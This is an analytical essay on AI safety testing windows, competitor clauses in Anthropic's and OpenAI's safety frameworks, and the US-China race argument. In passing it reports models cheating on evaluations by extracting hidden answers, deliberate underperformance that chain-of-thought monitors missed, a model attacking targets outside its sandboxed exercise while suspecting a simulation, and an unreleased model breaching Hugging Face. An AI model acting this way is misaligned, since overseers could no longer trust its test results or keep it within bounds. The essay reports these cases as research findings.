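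METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR (2026) does not give the number of days. It could test the final version and a second version without the usual refusals, and it could read the full chain of thought. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

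| Model | Tester | Time with the model | What limited the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo and AISI | A week or less | Short access; for Apollo, possible awareness of the tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not published | Cheating by the model |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo | 3 days | Short access; awareness of the tests |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | Not published | Limited time; some tests unfinished |

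METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the general trend in AI and on other test scores from OpenAI. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI reported only its own tests of whether Astra could fully automate AI research.

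These windows are only part of a model's testing time. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in that model's safeguards. Even so, Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its highest level of cybersecurity risk, and Apollo had about half as long with it as outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4 a year earlier. Apollo was testing for deception rather than hacking skill, but deception matters more in a model that can break into other people's computers.

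On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the launch, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. It listed this and other changes at the top of the card. Brookhaven did less to flag its panel's revision, though that revision came before the first collisions.

### Whether rival launches shortened the tests

Competing models arrive close together. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, about three weeks after Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that gave testers a finished model for the European code's 20 business days, or four weeks, might see a competitor launch in the meantime. That is a real disadvantage, but it doesn't explain a three-day testing window, because three weeks leaves room for much more testing.

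The reports of shortened tests also don't connect any of the tests to a particular rival's release. City AM describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly instead names DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. A list of competitors is much weaker evidence of race pressure than a launch date that moved because one of them had announced something. OpenAI's leaders set GPT-4o's date, and they may have had reasons other than a competitor.

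Competition is still a likely cause of the short testing windows. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI said at launch that Astra outperformed every rival. That claim loses its value once another company releases a better model. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and weaker than the evidence that the windows were short.

In the summer of 2026 the US government gave testers some extra time. OpenAI had shown the government GPT-5.6 in advance and, at the government's request, began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of partners while testing continued. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group included about 20 organisations and that OpenAI did not want such controls to become normal. METR published its findings on the day the preview began. OpenAI's card for the wider release was dated 9 July, so critics had nearly two weeks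 to read METR's report first.

The government had also restricted Anthropic. Two weeks before the preview, it had made the company suspend two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and it was only beginning to let customers use them again. OpenAI therefore probably lost less by waiting than it would have if its competitor had been free to sell. Restricting several companies at once can give them time for testing that none would want to take alone, although nobody had designed these restrictions as a joint pause.

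### Automation, early testing and customers

The best defence of shorter testing is that automated tests can now do far more in a day than people could. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. It ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one standard AI chip, or about a month on a thousand of them. OpenAI planned to continue the search after release.

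To test Astra, OpenAI took more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would continue each one. An automated monitor found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Behaviour this rare would be nearly impossible to measure by hand, so automation makes up for lost testing time when testers know what they are looking for and software can recognise it.

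Automated testing helps much less with deciding what a result means. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same runs, and more runs would not have settled how to count the cheating. Automated tests also depend on a model doing its best. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to give wrong answers deliberately in a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it hides its abilities on its own. If a model did, repeating the same tests would only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

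Evaluators can sometimes develop new kinds of test even with short access. AISI built one for Astra after AI models had attacked real open-source software. It gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in a simulated network and checked whether it tried to insert malicious code into software outside the exercise. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet. Astra often suspected that the network was simulated. When OpenAI published the card, AISI was still investigating whether this suspicion had affected Astra's behaviour.

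Developers can also gain testing time by starting before the model is finished. Apollo tested pre-release versions related to GPT-5.6, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, did the same with Astra. But a model may change a lot in the last few weeks, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so early testers may be studying a version that nobody will release. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control what it wrote in its chain of thought had grown especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. An early version would therefore have made the model look easier to supervise than it was. Developers can avoid much of this problem by letting testers start early and then repeat the most important tests on the final version, but the testers still need enough days at the end to do this.

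Finally, a company that releases an unsafe model may lose customers, which gives it a commercial reason to test properly. OpenAI's decisions provide some evidence for this. It accepted that GPT-5.6's stricter cybersecurity safeguards would sometimes hinder legitimate users. For Astra, it added a system that monitors for the model acting outside its instructions, which it said requires significant computing power. Business customers can receive the system's alerts.

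Customers mostly reward safety that they can see. A business will notice if a model deletes its files, but the victims of a biological attack aided by a model may not be customers. The complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card came from lawmakers, campaigners and policy experts. Few buyers would discover for themselves that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI disclosed this decline but released the model anyway, because Astra respected safety limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Apollo, which tested Astra for three days, had doubted that the low rates of misbehaviour it found proved much about the model's alignment.

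## Company safety rules that refer to competitors

The evidence that competition shortened safety tests is circumstantial, but AI companies have openly written competitors into their rules. OpenAI did so in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the Charter. OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of building AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

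Joining the leader would remove the race pressure between the two. But the promise covers only a rival that OpenAI trusts, and OpenAI would presumably decide which rivals qualify. It would not ease the pressure from a careless rival, the kind most likely to push others into cutting corners. OpenAI's *Safety* page still linked to the Charter in November 2026. Later that month, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted many AI companies to succeed rather than a race with one winner. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to support whichever project is ahead.

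The newer safety frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI address careless rivals through competitor clauses, which let a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The introduction to the 2025 edition calls the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Because the commitment covered training as well as release, Anthropic would have had to stop work on a model whose safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors were doing. Compton's reported limit on the risk of atmospheric ignition likewise did not depend on how close Germany was to a bomb.

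On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which it has since revised four times. Version 3.4 (2026), effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide list "unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans when it comes to AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep detailed logs of its AI development and systematically test how its models behave, but it does not guarantee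 a level of safety.

An appendix, which Anthropic introduced with version 3.0, describes when competitors' behaviour creates a duty.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
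| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

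The promises to delay apply only in an extreme case, because "highly capable" has a demanding definition. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible reason. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

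They also require no delay in the situation that worried Anthropic most, in which a competitor has an equally capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic does not define a significant lead in months or by any other measure, so its duty to wait ends when it stops believing that it is far enough ahead.

### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic's main reason for giving up its unconditional pledge is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

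GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI policy, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to find it. Such an incentive is a particular problem when the finding depends on subjective judgement. On 10 February, shortly before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

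The timing also allows a less flattering interpretation, since Anthropic relaxed its policy two weeks after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds. In its favour, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports for its stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by one of the people responsible for the change, says that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have read the policy as a binding promise to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter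 on the LessWrong copy objected that if the commitment had always been conditional, the policy could have said so directly, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change.

The commenter is right about the practical effect. A company that reserves the right to rewrite a promise still has to do so publicly and face criticism, as Anthropic did in February. If the rule already includes an exception based on what competitors do, the company can proceed without breaking or changing the rule.

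Anthropic attached procedures to the exception. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It might judge that AI systems like its own pose a high risk overall but go ahead partly because its models add little to that risk. In that case, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the report alone, but if the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

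These steps make it harder to cite a competitor casually, but none of them sets a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop. In April the company clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to do so.

### OpenAI's clause on unprotected rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous models into two levels. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

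The competitor clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements for that type of danger, on these conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
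- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after the framework's date. In one respect, though, the clause is stricter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI may act only on a competitor's confirmed release. Anthropic's main promise to delay applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, so a suspicion that one is close is enough to remove the duty.

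The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would have mattered to the Manhattan Project, because until late 1944 the Americans could neither confirm nor rule out that Germany was near a bomb. Given that uncertainty, a rule like OpenAI's would have kept every safeguard in place, while a rule like Anthropic's would have freed the project from any duty to wait.

A less noticed passage of OpenAI's framework is looser. Before any deployment, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have released and how well they appear to have protected it. The framework does not give this factor a weight, and none of the four conditions applies to it. A careless competitor could therefore lower the standard for an ordinary release without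 OpenAI using the clause or announcing anything.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to two events inside OpenAI. The company had found that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and during a test another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated that second model and so had not been monitoring it.

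OpenAI had apparently not published a new framework by the beginning of December, so the rewrite does not seem to have changed the competitor clause by then. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI judged the model Critical and linked to its April 2025 announcement of the existing rules. It had said in those rules that it expected to update them before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI has also published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, but there it describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

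### When a competitor has already released the danger

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Developer B has already released a similar model without safeguards.

Under OpenAI's framework, A's model counts as just as dangerous after B's release, because OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, before either model existed. But B's release can change the level of safeguards A needs. Once A has confirmed what B did, it may weaken its protections if it meets the other conditions. A must stay more protective than B, but any filter would satisfy that requirement because B has no safeguards. Whether A may weaken its protections therefore depends on its own estimate of the effect on overall risk.

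Anthropic's rules are firmer here. Under the old policy, A would have had to hold the model back until its safeguards were ready. Under the current one, protection against this kind of weapon is part of the plan the company expects to carry out regardless of competitors. Despite B's release, A would still need filters that block dangerous requests, controls on trusted users' exemptions from those filters, and continuing searches for ways around the filters.

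The result changes if both models can do all the work of a leading AI company's researchers. Under Anthropic's old policy, A would have needed adequate safeguards before continuing. Under the current policy, neither promise to delay applies, because A has no lead and B has no strong safety case. A may continue once it writes the required comparison with its competitors and gets approval from the board and the Trust.

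OpenAI would treat fully automated AI research as a Critical capability and halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Because the competitor clause also covers Critical capabilities, A could in principle set weaker safeguards than it would otherwise require. It would first have to argue that another barely protected system of this kind would not meaningfully increase the danger, which would be hard to do honestly. The Charter would not apply in either case, because it offers assistance only to a safety-conscious project.

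### The argument from marginal risk

The argument for such clauses rests on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other systems already pose. If attackers can use B's unprotected model, strict safeguards on A's model prevent few attacks but may still be a heavy burden on A. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory for its most capable training runs in 2026 adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. If A adopts protections like that and falls behind as a result, the world gains little safety and a careful developer loses some of its influence.

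This argument holds only to the extent that the two models' dangers overlap. Suppose B's model creates a 2 per cent chance of a serious attack in a year. If everyone who would misuse A's model would otherwise misuse B's, A's release leaves the risk at 2 per cent. If A's model reaches entirely different people and independently creates the same chance, the combined risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or almost 4 per cent. Real cases will usually fall in between, and a developer with many more users than B should expect to add more risk.

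The overlap may be small for a model that escapes its makers' control, because two badly supervised models can go wrong separately, and B's failure would not prevent A's. The argument therefore applies much better to misuse by people who can choose between models than to a model acting on its own. But OpenAI's clause covers every type of danger the framework tracks, including AI that improves itself.

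The asteroid test for colliders, which Adrian Kent rejected, also used an existing danger to excuse a new one. AI developers can defend this reasoning better than the physicists could, because a competitor's model may serve the same attackers as their own, whereas a collider's risk adds to the risk from asteroids. But a developer has to show, for each danger, that the two models would help the same attackers.

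Critics can also argue that when one company uses such an exception, it may give others a reason to use theirs. Suppose companies A, C and D all have clauses like OpenAI's. Company B releases a model without safeguards, and A weakens its own until they are only slightly better than B's. C now has two poorly protected competitors, so its strict safeguards appear to achieve even less, and it weakens them too. D then has three such competitors. Each company might sincerely conclude that its own change does not meaningfully increase the risk, because the earlier changes have already raised it. OpenAI says it included the duty to stay more protective than the competitor "to avoid a race to the bottom", but this only stops companies from becoming less protective than the worst of them.

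Felstead describes the same problem using a definition from Amanda Askell and colleagues' 2019 work on cooperation. In a collective action problem, all the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes that not cooperating is in its own interest.

Conditional promises can also raise standards. If competitors could prove that their most capable models were safe, Anthropic would have to match them, delaying its own models if necessary. This works only if developers can see one another's safeguards, and much of that information is private. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the evidence to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

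An agreement between companies would be more direct. Felstead lists several possible forms of cooperation, including a pause by competing developers if a model crosses an agreed safety threshold. But he explains that the companies worry about competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what coordination on safety the law allows. Legal doubt may be one reason each company has written its own conditions instead of negotiating shared ones.

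Altman and Brockman proposed shared rules in November. According to People Matters, they want every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, partly so that careful companies do not lose out. If all companies had to meet the same standard, each would have much less reason to cite a competitor's behaviour to justify its own. But the rules are still only a proposal, and the framework of Altman and Brockman's own company allows an exception when competitors are careless.

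### Whether anyone has invoked a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. In July 2026 Anthropic still described the situation it feared as one that had not arisen. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it has recently tightened its precautions against dangerous hacking ability. It added safeguards for Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave only a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for hacking and security research, when it launched on 5 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also both paused some work in 2026 while competitors carried on.

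Not every influence would appear in the public record, though, because OpenAI's committee can take competitors' releases into account in an ordinary decision without saying so. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is the clearest documented case of competition changing the conditions for a go-ahead. It weakened the pledge for every future model before any competitor had overtaken a developer that paused.

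## China as a reason to keep going

The competitors mentioned in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules are mainly other companies, but in debates about whether the whole American industry should slow down, the rival is China. Opponents of a slowdown usually say that Chinese developers would keep going and take the lead, giving an authoritarian government a technology of great military and economic value.

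### Who makes the argument

The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Trump refused. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump argued the United States was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that Trump also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

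Company leaders were using the argument years earlier. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Both men had a commercial interest in how the government responded, though that doesn't make them wrong about China.

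The China argument is weakest against rules that take hardly any time to follow. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists what safety advocates were asking of the largest companies in 2025, including publishing a safety policy, testing for help with biological weapons and protecting whistleblowers. It calls these "relatively cheap asks". A company could do all of them and lose very little ground to competitors. The argument matters much more for pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

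In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese politics and technology, that it was "absolutely correct" to say China would jump ahead if America slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown, but the same worry leads him to limit it. Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy at GovAI, quotes Amodei's statement that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have. If those companies slow down by more than their lead allows, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

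Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed something similar in June 2024. He wanted the United States to race hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would care enough about safety to use the lead that way.

Amodei's limit can be written as simple arithmetic. Suppose American developers start with a lead of *L* months and delay their progress by *S* months, and Chinese developers are delayed by *F* months as a result. The Americans stay ahead as long as:

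*S* − *F* < *L*

If China does not slow down at all, *F* is zero and the Americans will fall behind if they delay for longer than their lead. Whether pacing would put them behind therefore depends on how big their lead is and how much China's progress depends on America's.

### How big the lead is

The most common estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch compares models by their test results and dates each one by its public release. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes research on AI, puts the gap in December 2026 at six and a half months.

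Release dates probably understate the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analysis would add about two months to account for this, but its headline figure of six to seven months doesn't include that adjustment.

An average also hides how the gap changes over time. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that American models had been pulling further ahead for months, but everyone in American AI was now "a little bit afraid". The gap also depends on the task. Kumari cites data showing that some Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering work tracked by one measurement company, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models were better at the most complex tasks, where the most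 dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the lead from computing power instead. As ChinaTalk explains, the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how ability has risen with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that Chinese developers regain about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measured.

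ChinaTalk starts from the same gap of about seven months and estimates that distillation has saved Chinese developers 6.5 months, so their models would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. This estimate is much less certain than Epoch's, because there is little direct evidence about distillation and ChinaTalk relies on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. ChinaTalk also thinks Chinese developers gain from American work in other ways, which would make the gap without that help larger still.

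In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) doubts that months of research are the right measure of America's lead. He thinks its real advantage is computing power, and estimates that the United States has nine times as much as China. A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast, because doubling computing power does not double the pace of research. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could still run about nine times as many models in its economy and armed forces.

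| Estimate of the American lead | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months (Epoch) | Test results and public release dates | Leaves out the time models spend unreleased |
| 13 months, or 6.5 after distillation (Institute for Progress) | 16 times the computing power | Little direct evidence about distillation |
| 13 to 14 months without American help (ChinaTalk) | Epoch's gap plus the gain from distillation | Inherits the weaknesses of both |
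| 9 to 1 in computing power (Parrack) | Computing power in each country | Depends on export controls holding |

### Why a slowdown might reach China too

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. Once somebody else has gone first, a follower can distil the leader's models, copy methods that an American company has already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same specialised training data for much less.

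Suppose a Chinese developer depends entirely on American releases and needs seven months to match each one. An American company finishes a model in January and releases it in February, so the Chinese match arrives in September. If the company holds the model back for another six months, until August, the match arrives the following March. The gap measured from release is still seven months, but the gap measured from when the American company finished its model grows from eight months to fourteen. No real developer is so dependent, so the true effect would be smaller.

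However, withholding models from release does not slow their development. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an unreleased model. Pacing development would mean limiting what companies do internally, for instance by capping the computing power they use for research or how far they let AI automate that research.

ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under limits like these, but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months. That is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. American companies would lose about three months if they gave up half their computing power, and about six and a half if they gave up three-quarters. This calculation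 assumes that the past relationship between computing power and ability holds and that China gets no more chips in the meantime.

*America First* reaches a similar conclusion from Kimi K3, which in its view borrowed something from American models. It argues that slowing American capabilities would probably slow open models, which anyone can download, in the rest of the world. But it relies on one researcher's rough estimate of how much K3 borrowed, and acknowledges that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American developers now use.

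One objection to that last point is that Chinese developers may not need much help, because they have had to work with fewer chips and have found ways to do more with each one. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more of these improvements, and that Chinese discoveries spread to American companies anyway. This is a reasonable general expectation, but it does not rule out a single Chinese breakthrough during an American slowdown.

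A second difficulty is that American companies are trying to stop distillation. They now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the defences work, China should fall further behind, so the United States could slow down more and still be ahead. But China would also depend less on new American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China's progress.

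The defences may not hold. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning helps least with software, because customers can see the edits a model makes to their files and anyone can check the code by running it. Anthropic linked 151 million exchanges with its models to a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

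China could also steal the models. Parrack warns that the American lead is close to an illusion if a foreign government can copy a finished model or its makers' secrets overnight, and he does not think the companies are on course to prevent such theft. He treats this as a reason for pacing, which would give them time to improve their security. Opponents could equally say that the companies should secure their models first and slow down afterwards.

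Export controls are another weak point. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies can rent them in South-East Asian data centres. The administration has done little about smuggling there, and it has been willing to sell China one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. That looks inconsistent with a race, as Rendall and colleagues point out. But Washington also fears losing access to rare-earth metals that China controls and American weapons makers need, which could explain its leniency even if it believes it is in a race.

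Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its companies' computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. The leading American company would then have less than 3.5 times as much computing power as the pooled Chinese companies, and possibly no advantage at all. The nine-to-one national advantage would help only if the American companies could be made to cooperate, which competition law discourages.

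### What Chinese officials and commentators say

In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took this as the start of a contest. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the word "race" hides how different the two countries' aims are. Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to make their own chips and to get more from less computing power, and Chinese companies lead in physical AI, such as robots. American companies, backed by private money, lead in larger and more sophisticated models. These differences don't show that China would turn down a chance to lead in such models too.

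Two days after Amodei published his essay, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about his claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. He called for all parties to develop the technology together. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

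Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, was more hostile, accusing American executives of calling for restraint to protect their market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term advantage into permanent barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that these companies could afford audits and safety tests, while smaller competitors would struggle to. The article pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power.

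The charge has some substance. Amodei combined his call for pacing with a call for tighter chip controls on China, so Chinese readers had good reason to see an attempt to stay ahead. Americans have made the same accusation, including Sacks, who called the proposal regulatory capture. But Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026, which weakens the paper's objection that a company that believed in slowing down would act accordingly. And even if the motive is selfish, the danger could still be real.

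A Chinese interview about Kimi K3, published by Fudan University with the news site Guancha.cn, says three successive US administrations have agreed that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI. If people in Beijing expect this view to continue whoever is president, they have little reason to take an American slowdown as a friendly gesture.

The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in 2024, and in September 2026, the month Xi Jinping visited the White House, they agreed to hold another. According to Kumari, Amodei had thought the easiest agreement such talks might reach would ban a few dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for the most serious risks, create a global standards body or limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He thought a broad limit on the pace of development would be much harder still, because each side would gain so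 much by cheating. Any agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that a violation could not give one side an overwhelming military advantage.

### Whether believing in the race creates it

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race on its AI work, and does not talk publicly as though it wants to reach superintelligence first.

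American experts have misjudged a rival before, as they did Germany's progress towards a bomb. In the late 1950s, they believed the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. The Air Force and CIA predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by about 1960. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, while the Americans had around forty. By then the United States had sped up its own missile programme, and it did not slow down when it learned the truth.

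A rival can also act on a false belief. In the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, although President Nixon had shut the American programme down. Partly for that reason, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Chinese leaders might react to American talk of a race in the same way.

Qian thinks that the American fear is now more psychological than technical. People who accept that Chinese models are behind still worry that some other Chinese advantage will soon matter more, but she argues that these advantages are usually exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. A few prominent researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers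 at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. China's wealth of data is also less useful than it sounds, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web and developers everywhere train on much the same material.

Her case is strong against the claim that China is about to leap ahead, but weaker against the fear that it will catch up. Unlike Germany in 1945, China has developers in the race, anyone can download many of their models, and independent researchers can measure how close they are. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted that China would match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House, by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* said he might be wrong by a few months at most, and in December 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent within months.

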